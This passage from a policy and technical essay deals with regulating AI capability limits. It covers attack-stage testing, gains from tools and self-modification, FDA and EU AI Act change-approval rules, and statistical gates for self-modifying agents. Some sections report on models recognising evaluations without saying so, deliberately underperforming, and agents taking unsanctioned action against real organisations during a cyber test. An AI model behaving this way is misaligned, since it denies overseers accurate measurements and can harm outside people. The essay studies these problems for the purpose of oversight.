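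A different test showed a large but less dramatic improvement. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the models on 226 challenges based on real systems and grouped by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%).

Both results can be right, because a long attack works only if every stage of it works. Imagine an attack with 20 stages and a model that has the same chance of getting through each one:

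- at 80% per stage, it completes 0.8^20, or about 1%, of attacks;
- at 90%, it completes about 12%;
- at 99%, it completes about 82%.

The model's skill at each stage improves by less than a quarter, yet it goes from almost never completing the whole attack to usually completing it. This is a simplification, because real agents can go back and retry a stage, but it explains why a pass-or-fail test of a long task gives so little warning. A regulator would do better to count how many stages a model completes, or to use a graded set of challenges, and to act when those scores rise. The long task is still useful for checking whether the model can combine the stages into a real attack.

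### When ability grows but the weights don't

A model that passes a test and then gets better without anyone retraining it is harder for a regulator to deal with than one that is retrained between tests.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define such non-model gains as capability improvements that don't come from pretraining or from standard post-training. One way to write this in symbols is to let C(M, S) be the best score that model M reaches in set-up S, where the set-up includes its running time, software and other resources. The non-model gain from moving to a better set-up is then

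C(M, S₂) − C(M, S₁)

A test before release measures what a model can do in one set-up. A limit on capability should apply to every set-up that someone could realistically build around the same model, and the tester hasn't seen most of them.

Goemans and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gain:

- **Inference gain** comes from more computation while the model runs. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini when researchers had it produce and combine many attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
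- **Systems gain** comes from tools, prompts, teams of agents and other additions. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw.
- **Asset gain** comes from things that the developer and testers don't have, such as classified data, secret software flaws or specialised equipment. Few people hold such assets, but it is also very hard for anyone else to estimate what a model could do with them.

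The category of systems gain also includes fine-tuning for a narrow use, which changes the model's weights. The other examples do not change the weights, and a test of the original set-up would miss all of them. They are also cheap compared with training a new model. Once somebody publishes a good way to connect a model to its tools, everyone can copy it.

One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep ran on a model near the frontier, and no software built around a 2019 model would have made it a good hacker. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing models remains important, but reply that non-model gains make widely available models more capable, so more people can reach a dangerous level even if the best models don't improve. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if some of the responsibility moved from model developers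 to the companies that build on their models. However, AISI's results with larger budgets independently support their technical point.

They also suggest that testers ask what someone with a given amount of money and skill could get a model to do in a given time, instead of trying to find the most it could ever do.

### A system that writes its own tools

An agent that rewrites its own tools produces systems gains itself, as part of its normal work. For example, a newer model gained about 40 points from the tools that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved.

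Testers could respond by making self-modification part of the test. They would put the agent in a sealed environment, give it two weeks to improve itself at the restricted skill, and then score the modified agent. If the limit is 40% on a hacking test, an agent might score 22% on the first day and 47% after the two weeks. It would pass the usual test but fail this one, even though both tests start with the same weights.

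The result would still depend on luck, because the search might miss a useful tool that it would find next time. If the tester records only whether an agent ends up over the limit, the whole two-week search counts as one trial. With n = 1, the formula above shows that a single search ending below the limit is compatible with a 95% chance that the next one ends above it. Ten searches that all end below the limit are still compatible with a 26% chance. The tester can learn more from the scores, since ten searches that all finished between 24% and 28% would make a score of 40% look unlikely, at least for searches of that length.

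In a test like this, testers deliberately try to build what the limit forbids, so the test environment has to contain it. That can't be taken for granted. AISI has disclosed that during one of its own routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

Some future systems may also change their weights while in use, which Goemans and colleagues call continual learning. They note that current models mostly don't do this because learning new tasks tends to damage old skills. If that problem is solved, ordinary use could make a certificate for one set of weights out of date, and a model could also accidentally lose some of its safety training.

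### Models that recognise a test

A model may be able to tell that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes three easily confused things: recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it.

A model's ability to recognize tests and its tendency to mention them can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's comparison of two older Anthropic models. When AISI asked them afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the problem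 was shrinking.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models extremely rarely mentioned being tested, but the researchers thought it likely that models sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that when open-weight models reasoned openly about being tested, this had little effect on their answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often. Most of this research asks whether models behave more safely when they recognise a test, so it is weaker evidence on whether they hide abilities. A model that held back on purpose would produce the same record of failures as one that couldn't do the task, and more trials wouldn't tell them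 apart.

### What a margin buys, and what it costs

The most direct way for a regulator to allow for all this is to retest a system whenever it has gained a set amount, for example 5 points on a cheap general benchmark. The runs are affordable. Twelve at $168 each cost about $2,000, so repeating them after each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds would cost about $161,000. Time is a bigger problem, because the machine finished a round roughly every four hours. If a typical test run takes 15 hours, the system will have changed three or four times before the result is in.

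Good tests are even scarcer. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. According to Infobae, AISI warned that at this pace models may overtake new simulations before anyone finishes building them. A rule that requires frequent retesting therefore also requires continued funding for new tests.

Testers can also train the model further on the restricted skill before testing it. This shows what a user who could fine-tune the model might achieve, and it should also make it harder for the model to keep underperforming deliberately, since the training rewards success. AISI found in October that removing hazardous data from the training of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning, so a test without further training could have made those models look safer than they were. But testers need specialist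 staff, hazardous training material and access to the weights, and they end up with a more dangerous model that they have to guard or delete. If a model stays on its developer's servers and can't train itself, the test may also measure a capability that no user could bring out.

The simplest margin is a gap between the pass mark and the limit. Take a limit of 60% on a test of 100 independent tasks. With scores in the thirties, chance alone can move the result by about 9 points either way. If better tools might add 12 points and the system might gain 5 more before the next test, the full margin is

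9 + 12 + 5 = 26 points

and the pass mark is 34%. A gap costs nothing to run, but a system may have to give up useful abilities to stay below it.

Margins also shrink as models improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months three months earlier (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). At that rate, a developer whose models could handle tasks half as long as the limit allowed would reach the limit in under five months. If AI speeds up research, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, margins will shrink faster.

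The case against margins is that they forbid many harmless systems. Suppose the limit is 60%, and a system scores 38% with ordinary tools and 42% with the best tools anyone can build. The system fails because a 26-point margin sets the pass mark at 34%, even though its best score is 18 points under the limit. That margin assumes the worst case for every source of error at once. When errors are independent, engineers often add their squares and take the square root, which here gives a margin of about 16 points and a pass mark of 44%, so the system would pass. This method is hard to justify for a self-modifying system because better tools and growth before the next test are largely the same thing, so the errors they cause are not independent, and both push the score up.

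Some gains are too large for a gap between the pass mark and the limit to cover. Allowing for a 40-point improvement like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would mean lowering the pass mark to 6%, and almost no capable system would qualify. A regulator has little choice but to retest systems that can improve this much.

Deciding who has to prove what is similarly difficult. While it was still testing Astra, OpenAI acted on the basis that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. AISI's later results suggest this was right. As a general rule, however, this standard would eventually cover every strong model, because no number of failures rules an ability out completely. A workable rule has to set an acceptable level of doubt. For example, it could require 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 1%, which takes about 300 failures in a row.

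A fixed margin also penalises careful testing. A developer that works hard at elicitation gets a higher score than a rival that doesn't, and so is more likely to fail. A regulator could correct this by making the margin smaller when the test is better. In the example, a developer that had already tried the best available tools wouldn't need the 12 points allowed for them, so its pass mark would rise from 34% to 46%. The system that scored 38% with ordinary tools would fail, but after thorough testing it would score 42% and pass.

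## Approving changes before they are made

Retesting a system after every change is slow, and much of the effort is wasted if the regulator would have accepted most of the changes anyway. Medical device regulators faced a mild form of this problem when manufacturers wanted to keep retraining AI software that was already in use. They solved it by approving a device together with a described range of future changes. This is probably the closest thing to a capability envelope in current law.

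### The US plan for medical devices

A manufacturer normally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, it can skip this step for changes listed in a predetermined change control plan, if the FDA authorised the plan along with the device and the manufacturer follows it. The plan can cover changes that people make and changes that the software makes automatically as it learns.

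*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists the three parts the FDA expects in such a plan. The current version, dated August 2025, includes the same three. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), of the law firm Ballard Spahr, note that this version also covers when a change still needs a new application.

The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA wants a limited number, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on more data from the same kind of patient, or to accept images from another make of scanner. The manufacturer also has to state how often it expects to make changes, whether people or software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same ones.

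The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The manufacturer must set the pass marks in advance and keep the test data out of development. It then compares the changed device with the original version and the most recent one. If a change fails for a reason connected with the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and leaves the change out.

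The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how one change might affect another, and the combined effect of making them all.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies the device detects stays within a set margin of the original's. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original detects 90% and the margin is 2 points. If the manufacturer shows that a retrained model detects at least 88% and gives significantly fewer false alarms, it can release the model without applying again.

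In another version of the example, retraining leaves both numbers unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to add this to the device's stated uses, but it has to submit a new application because the plan included neither the new ability nor a way to test it.

A manufacturer will also probably need a new application if it makes a planned change without following the protocol, and will generally need one to alter the plan itself. A plan cannot include changes that take a device outside its intended use, the purpose the FDA authorised it for. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA can seize the devices or seek an injunction.

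The authorised changes that the FDA has described are modest. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, an FDA official named Paulsen told a panel that the agency had authorised at least a handful of plans for changes such as using a device with an additional compatible component or adding a human genetic variant.

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and concluded that unidentified barriers remain. Some devices may not change enough to need a plan. Many manufacturers may also be unable to say in advance how they will want to change even a narrow product, which would be a bad sign for extending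 the scheme to general ones. Even so, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for adopting such plans in August 2026, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and risk management. They need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to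 a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the EU left both provisions unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. The amendments did postpone the high-risk rules, so the European version has no track record yet. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

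The European approach also gives companies more discretion than the American one. The FDA has to review every change in a plan before it authorises the plan. Under the AI Act, providers carry out the assessment themselves for most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment. A company can therefore both write the list of future changes and decide that it is acceptable.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes one criterion in the broader EU product-safety test as whether a change takes a product "outside the envelope of the original risk assessment". Some of CERRE's corporate members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. The criterion is easy to apply when a retailer adds video analysis to a tool that ranked written job applications. It is harder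 to apply if the retailer only retrains the tool on the past year's applications, which may slightly shift its accuracy for different groups. It is also harder if the retailer lowers the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist, which could change the tool's risks without changing any code or training data.

In a more troubling example from CERRE, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of each patient's operation and another that uses this estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The maker of the risk system releases a planned update that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores that it was never tested on and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it. Each product could stay within its approved range while the two together behaved in ways that nobody had assessed.

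General-purpose models come under a different part of the Act, which requires no approval before release. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that changes another company's model may become responsible as a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

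This threshold is high. For the 30-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, a third is 9 × 10^23 operations, enough to train on another five trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^19 operations, which is 50,000 times less. A company could give the model a dangerous specialist skill with that little compute and stay far below the threshold. The test also applies only when someone other than the original developer makes the change. A developer whose own model improves itself is already the provider, so the guideline adds nothing in that case.

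### Who writes the list when the system invents the changes

The FDA's scheme assumes that the manufacturer decides what to change, or at least what kind of change its software may make. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent chose each new feature itself. A comparison with the patient monitor shows how much of a plan the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers could have written in advance.

| Part of the plan | Patient monitor | Darwin Gödel Machine |
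|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retraining on more data to reduce false alarms | Any edit to the agent's own Python code |
| Test for accepting a change | Fewer false alarms, with detection close to the original's | The agent runs and can still edit code |
| Outer limit | Detecting instability in intensive care | None on ability |

The developers could have written a better acceptance test, but listing the changes in advance would have been harder. Someone might have predicted that the agent would learn to view part of a file, but if the developers could have listed every useful change it would invent, they would have had little need for the agent.

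The system could write the list of changes as it goes, describing each one and waiting for approval before making it. At the machine's pace, a single system would submit about six applications a day.

Another option is for the developer to specify limits on the changes instead of the changes themselves. The developer would name the files the agent may edit, the files it may never touch (such as its tests and network permissions), and the scores it must stay above or below. The FDA leaves some room for this. For automatic updates, it suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on the range of changes, and it recommends that they discuss such plans with the agency before they apply.

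An official who knows that a manufacturer will retrain a model on scans from a new machine can consider in advance what might go wrong with those scans. If the official knows only which files may change, they can anticipate much less, and safety depends mostly on the automatic check that accepts or rejects each edit.

The impact assessment also becomes unmanageable as the number of changes grows. A plan with five changes has 10 pairs that might affect each other, and an official could read about all of them. A plan with 80 changes, one for each round the Darwin Gödel Machine ran, has 3,160.

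A developer would prefer a broad plan because it means fewer applications later. Under the FDA's guidance, more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes, so officials can reasonably ask for more testing when a plan is broad. In the EU, a provider that assesses its own system can decide how broad the plan is and how much testing to do without having to persuade anyone beforehand.

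### What could replace intended use

Intended use limits the changes a plan can permit, and the AI Act's "intended purpose" sets a similar limit. Article 3(12) defines this purpose as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. That works tolerably well for a monitor, which has one use. A general assistant is meant for almost anything its users want, so an update that made it excellent at breaking into computer networks wouldn't change its intended purpose.

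In the FDA's patient monitor example, the manufacturer wants to advertise the model's new ability to predict instability. The model has that ability even if no one advertises it, but the example doesn't cover a manufacturer that releases the model without mentioning it. This might not matter much for a monitor, because the ability does nothing until someone connects it to an alarm or a display. But an agent that has learned to hack can use that skill even if no one changes its label.

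CERRE points to a similar difficulty with agents in ordinary companies. An agent with access to a firm's information systems might start doing high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, as one step in a larger task, without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment. CERRE concludes that the Act's rule on changes of purpose doesn't suit a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. General-purpose systems also lack an initial assessment to compare later versions against.

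Measured limits are the most practical replacement for intended use. After each change or group of changes, the system would have to stay below a set score in every restricted domain. The developer would then have to look for dangerous abilities, whereas the monitor's manufacturer noticed one by chance.

Measured limits miss any ability that nobody thought to measure, whereas approval for an intended use excludes everything it doesn't list. A regulator could try to close this gap by requiring a new application for every unplanned ability, as in the monitor example. Because general models acquire unplanned abilities all the time, and most are harmless, the rule would have to apply only to abilities that could do serious harm. Someone would have to judge whether each new ability met that test after it appeared.

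### Ten small updates

Suppose a developer must apply again whenever an update makes a system more than 5% better than the previous version. The developer releases ten updates, each of which improves the system by 4%:

1.04^10 ≈ 1.48

The system is now 48% better than the one the regulator approved, and the developer has never had to apply.

The compute guideline has a similar gap if each company counts only its own work. If ten companies work on a model in turn, each using 10% as much computation as its original training, each stays well below the one-third threshold, but together they use as much as the original developer did.

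The obvious fix is to compare each update with the version that the regulator approved. The first update, at 4%, still doesn't need approval. The second brings the total increase to 8.2% (1.04^2 = 1.0816), so the developer has to apply for approval.

The FDA already does something like this when it asks manufacturers to test against the original device as well as the latest version. US law also guards against drift from one product to the next. Many devices reach the market because their makers show they are equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a plan for changes, the maker must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under that plan. The maker can use a changed version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

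The repair means more applications. The table assumes ten updates of 4% each, and that every approval makes the newly approved version the baseline.

| Gain over the approved version that triggers an application | Applications in ten updates | Largest gain between applications |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | 5 | 4% |
| More than 10% | 3 | 8% |
| More than 20% | 2 | 17% |

If each application takes two months, the 5% trigger adds ten months of waiting, and the 20% trigger adds four. A higher trigger saves time but lets the system change more before anyone outside the company looks at it.

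The developer also has to keep the approved version in working order, with its original tools, so that testers can run it and the updated version under the same conditions. Repeated updates can push scores so close to the test's maximum that it can't register further improvement. If the approved version scored 60%, thirteen updates that each raised the previous score by 4% would bring it to almost 100%.

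Gains are easier to measure when each version is compared with the original rather than with the previous version. An update that raises a score from 60% to 62.4% is a 4% relative gain, but testers would need about 6,500 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance. Most tests are too small for that. After ten such updates, the score would be about 89%, and a few dozen tasks would be enough to distinguish that version from the original.

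Regulators also need to interpret "4% better" carefully. If a system's success rate rises from 90% to 93.6%, that is a 4% increase, but its failure rate falls by more than a third. For an attack with many stages, the drop in failures may matter much more than the 4% increase.

As a lighter fix, CERRE suggests periodically checking whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges that this would raise compliance costs. The AI Act has a somewhat similar rule for systems that an outside body certifies. Their certificates last four or five years at most, and renewal requires a new assessment. Such intervals may suit a product with a few updates a year. But the Darwin Gödel Machine completes ten rounds in less than two days, and at that pace an annual check would come after about 2,000 rounds. For a system like that, the size of the change has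 to trigger the review, because any practical interval between scheduled checks would be too long.

### Narrow devices and frontier models

The case for approving changes in advance is strong for narrow systems that adapt. A patient monitor has one job, and its manufacturer can count missed emergencies and false alarms and has a fairly good idea of how more data will affect it. Without advance approval, hospitals have to keep using a worse version while the manufacturer seeks permission to release a better one. CERRE makes a similar argument about European law, saying that frequent updates are a normal part of building AI systems and that too broad a definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving them.

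People who know how a frontier model will be changed often can't predict even roughly what the change will do, but this argument assumes they can. If Anthropic had needed an approved plan before it trained Claude Mythos Preview, an honest plan would have listed the training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, but not the hacking skill that came from it.

Pre-approval might work for general ability, because the overall progress of frontier models appears fairly predictable. Google DeepMind's internal index, for example, rose at a steady rate. A plan could therefore approve a range of scores without listing the changes that would produce them. But regulators mostly care about particular abilities, and those can change abruptly, as the Zero Energy results showed.

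Many products fall between these two cases because companies now build narrow tools on general models. In one version of CERRE's recruitment example, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. The tool still ranks job applicants, and a plan could list "newer model" as a future change, but an assessor would learn almost nothing from that entry about how the rankings might differ. A sensible rule might allow advance approval of retraining and adjustments within tested limits, but require a new assessment whenever the underlying model changes.

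That division wouldn't work for a self-modifying agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points from edits to its own tools, and the evolved agent gained only about 10 more from a newer model. A rule that required review for new models but not for edits to tools would have missed the larger gain. For an agent like this, the trigger for review has to be the total gain in restricted abilities since the last approval, whatever changes produced it.

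## What mathematics says about checking self-modifications

An automatic check may accept or reject thousands of changes that a self-modifying agent makes to itself, so a regulator needs to know what the check can guarantee over the whole sequence. Researchers have recently proved several theorems about this. The theorems do not prove that safe self-modification is impossible, although some of them sound as if they do.

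### The gate as a formal object

Let θ stand for everything about a system that can change, such as its weights, code and tools. In round n, the system or a separate program proposes a new version, θ′. A modification gate is a procedure that takes the current version and the proposed one and returns a decision:

θₙ = θ′ if the gate accepts

θₙ = θₙ₋₁ if the gate rejects

The next proposal builds on θₙ, so the effects of a bad acceptance can persist.

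Two numbers describe how good a gate is. The false acceptance rate, δ, is the chance that it accepts a bad change, and the true acceptance rate is the chance that it accepts a good one. A gate that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but is useless, because it also rejects every good change. In most of the research, a bad change is one that makes the system worse at its task. A regulator would care more about a change that takes the system over a limit in a restricted domain, and a guarantee against the first kind of change doesn't automatically cover the second.

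The original idea was to allow no false acceptances at all. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that searches for mathematical proofs about itself, starting from axioms that describe its hardware, environment, code and goal. It makes a rewrite only after proving that doing so now would achieve more than leaving the code alone and possibly finding a better rewrite later. Under this rule it may rewrite any part of itself, even the part that searches for proofs. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that it can never prove some true statements, and limits on time and memory rule out many more. A "proved" improvement could also do harm if the axioms misdescribe the environment. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and practical systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine test their changes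 instead.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a gate based on testing accepts only 0.1% of bad changes. If it faces 1,000 bad changes and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. The calculation assumes that every proposal is bad. If only one in ten is, 1,000 proposals include about 100 bad ones and the risk is about 10%. It then takes 10,000 proposals to reach 63%. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, a company running 100 such agents would make that many in less than three weeks.

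The standard remedy is to make the gate stricter as the count rises. If its false acceptance rate for the nth change is 0.01/n², the rates are 1%, 0.25%, 0.11% and so on, and they add up to

0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.01 × π²/6 ≈ 0.0164

The chance of ever accepting a bad change then stays near 1.6%, even if the system proposes changes forever and all of them are bad.

The gate pays for this by rejecting improvements. Suppose it gives each change a score, and the scores of good and bad changes form two bell curves of the same width, with the good ones higher on average. The best such gate accepts everything above a cutoff. If it accepts a share δ of the bad changes, it accepts this share of the good ones:

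Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

Δ is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The table applies the formula to a weak test (Δ = 1) and a strong one (Δ = 4).

| Change | Allowed false acceptance rate | Good changes accepted, weak test | Good changes accepted, strong test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 9% | 95% |
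| 10th | 0.01% | 0.3% | 61% |
| 100th | 0.0001% | 0.009% | 23% |
| 1,000th | 0.000001% | 0.0002% | 5% |

With the weak test, the true acceptance rates add up to only about 0.25 over an infinite sequence of changes, so the gate would probably never accept anything, even if every proposal were good.

### When bounded risk stops improvement

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asked whether a gate can avoid this trade-off over an unlimited number of changes. Its false acceptance rates would have to add up to a finite number, so that the system has a real chance of never accepting an unsafe change. Its true acceptance rates would also have to add up to infinity, so that the system never stops accepting good changes.

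Scrivens proved that a gate can't meet both conditions if it classifies changes by a summary of their features, safe and unsafe changes overlap in that summary, and δ shrinks at least as fast as c/n^p for some p above 1, as it does in the 0.01/n² schedule. The proof also needs a technical condition on how much the two groups differ, which bell curves satisfy.

The overlap means that any set of summaries containing some safe changes also contains some unsafe ones. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on each round:

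true acceptance rate ≤ C × δ^β

C and β depend on the two groups, and β is less than 1. When δ falls like 1/n², the right-hand side falls like 1/n^(2β), and these terms have a finite sum as long as β is greater than 1/2. Scrivens shows that a suitable β exists for every schedule of this form.

Both conditions can hold if the gate tightens more slowly. A schedule such as 1/(n ln² n) still has a finite total, but it shrinks slowly enough that the true acceptance rates can add up to infinity. Improvement would be very slow, though. Scrivens also calculated the most good changes that any such gate could accept in a fixed number of rounds. With Δ = 1 and a very loose budget, in which false acceptance rates add up to 1, the limit is about 33 of 10,000 good changes, or about 87 of a million.

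The theorem doesn't apply if safe and unsafe changes don't overlap, for example because the system can only choose from changes that someone has already checked. It also matters much less for a system that will make only about 100 changes.

The result also assumes that the test doesn't keep improving. If the overlap comes from sampling error, a longer test reduces it, because Δ grows with the square root of the number of test tasks. Under the 0.01/n² schedule, a gate that accepts half of all good changes needs a Δ of 2.3 for the first change, 4.8 for the hundredth and 5.6 for the thousandth. The hundredth change therefore needs a test about four times as long as the first, and the thousandth about six times. Many developers could run tests that long. But the theorem matters most when the overlap comes from something the tasks don't measure, such as a change that looks harmless in every test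 but does harm elsewhere, because adding tasks doesn't help then.

Scrivens's own solution is a gate that verifies a change instead of classifying it. The gate starts from a version shown to be safe by some margin and needs an upper limit on how quickly the system's behaviour can change as its parameters change. Dividing the margin by that limit gives a radius around the original parameters within which every version is safe. Suppose a robot arm passes 10 centimetres from an obstacle, and each unit of change in its parameters moves its path by at most 2 centimetres. Every version less than 5 units from the original will miss the obstacle, so the gate can accept all of them with no false acceptances.

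The theorem does not apply to this gate, largely because the gate uses all the parameters rather than a summary of them. A safe system and an unsafe one can have the same summary, which causes the overlap, but any exact set of parameters is either safe or unsafe.

The gate can accept changes forever, but every version has to stay within a fixed radius of the original, and someone has to verify a new starting point before the system can move beyond that radius. Scrivens calculated that only about two training steps fit inside the radius for a language model the size of Qwen-7B, which has about seven billion parameters.

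Scrivens tested this in practice on GPT-2, a small and old language model. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, stayed below twice its starting value. Scrivens estimated the rate of change by experiment and didn't prove it. All 50 changes tried inside the radius were safe, but Scrivens had capped that radius at 2.53. The margin and the estimated rate imply a radius of about 97, so the experiment is weak evidence that the formula's own radius would have been safe.

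The larger obstacle for a restricted domain is that nobody knows what the margin would be. Engineers can measure the distance from a robot arm to a wall, but there is no comparable distance between a model's parameters and the ability to break into a network.

### Statistical gates in practice

Medical statisticians worked on this problem before AI agents could rewrite their own code. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied automatic approval of updates under the change plans that the FDA was then proposing. The main concern was "bio-creep", a term from drug trials for small permitted losses in performance that add up over repeated approvals, even if every test gives the right answer. In simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval rules. Rules that limited errors across the whole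 sequence of updates controlled it and still approved most useful updates.

Those simulations assumed that the patients stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such methods control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A hospital's patients change over the years, and the tasks people give an AI agent can change much faster.

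In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test and gave the system a fixed error budget for its lifetime. Each test uses up part of the budget, whether or not the change passes. In one experiment, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation over 40 rounds, and the team ran 2,000 of these sequences. A gate that accepted any change that looked better on eight test tasks let in at least one harmful change in 76.5% of the sequences. The gate with the error budget let in none, and the program finished with a slightly better score, 77.7% against 75.8%, but it needed about nine times as many test results. When the team required more precise answers from the calculation, the extra testing brought no benefit, since the simpler gate also let in no harmful changes and the two programs finished with the same score.

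The team also calculated how a lifetime budget affects small improvements. With at most 512 observations per change, their test had a 28.7% chance of accepting a particular small improvement at an error level of 5%. By the tenth test, the budget allowed an error level of only about 0.05%, and the chance fell to 4.6%. No test with that many observations could have exceeded 14.6% at that level. Wu and colleagues proved that if the evidence for each change can't exceed a fixed strength, a gate with a finite budget will eventually stop accepting changes. They add that this needn't happen if the evidence can keep growing, which fits the calculation about longer tests.

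A gate can accept more improvements if it tolerates some mistakes. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) limit the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. Each acceptance lets the gate be less strict afterwards, because one mistake among 20 accepted changes is a smaller share than one among five. They tested their gate on agents that rewrote their own prompts, tools and other software for reading and programming tasks. When a gate accepted every change that raised the test score, 45.6% of the accepted changes made the agent worse. Their gate reduced this to 2.8%, and agents also improved more than under the other statistical gates they tried.

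Allowing a limited share of accepted changes to be bad is probably the right approach for ordinary performance, since later improvements can make up for a bad change. It is much less suitable for a restricted domain. With a 5% limit, 200 accepted changes could include about ten bad ones, and even one may be too many if it teaches an agent to break widely used ciphers.

### Limiting everything the system could become

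*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows how a single set of test examples can cover every version a system might turn into, provided that those versions have limited capacity. A gate then doesn't need a separate allowance of error for each change.

Capacity here means how many different patterns a family of predictors can fit, in the statistical sense. The usual measure is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible combination of yes and no. For example, a rule might split a line at one point and answer yes on one side and no on the other. Such rules can label two points in all four ways, but none can label three points yes, no, yes, so their VC dimension is 2. More flexible curves can handle more points. Polynomials of degree 99 can match any labels on 100 points, even labels chosen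 by coin flips. If a learner may use such curves, a perfect score on 100 points is no evidence that it will be right about the next one.

An agent can reach this position through a series of steps that each look reasonable. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that classifies points with a polynomial and raises the degree by one whenever that improves its own measure of success. With no cap on the degree, the agent ends up with a family of curves that could have fitted any data.

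The theorem concerns the set of all predictors that an agent could reach under its own rule for changing itself. Wang and colleagues call this set the "policy-reachable envelope", which is different from a capability envelope. They assume that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution. The guarantee is that, whatever that distribution is, enough examples will bring a learner close to the best predictor in the set. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds when the agent modifies itself if and only if the whole set has finite capacity.

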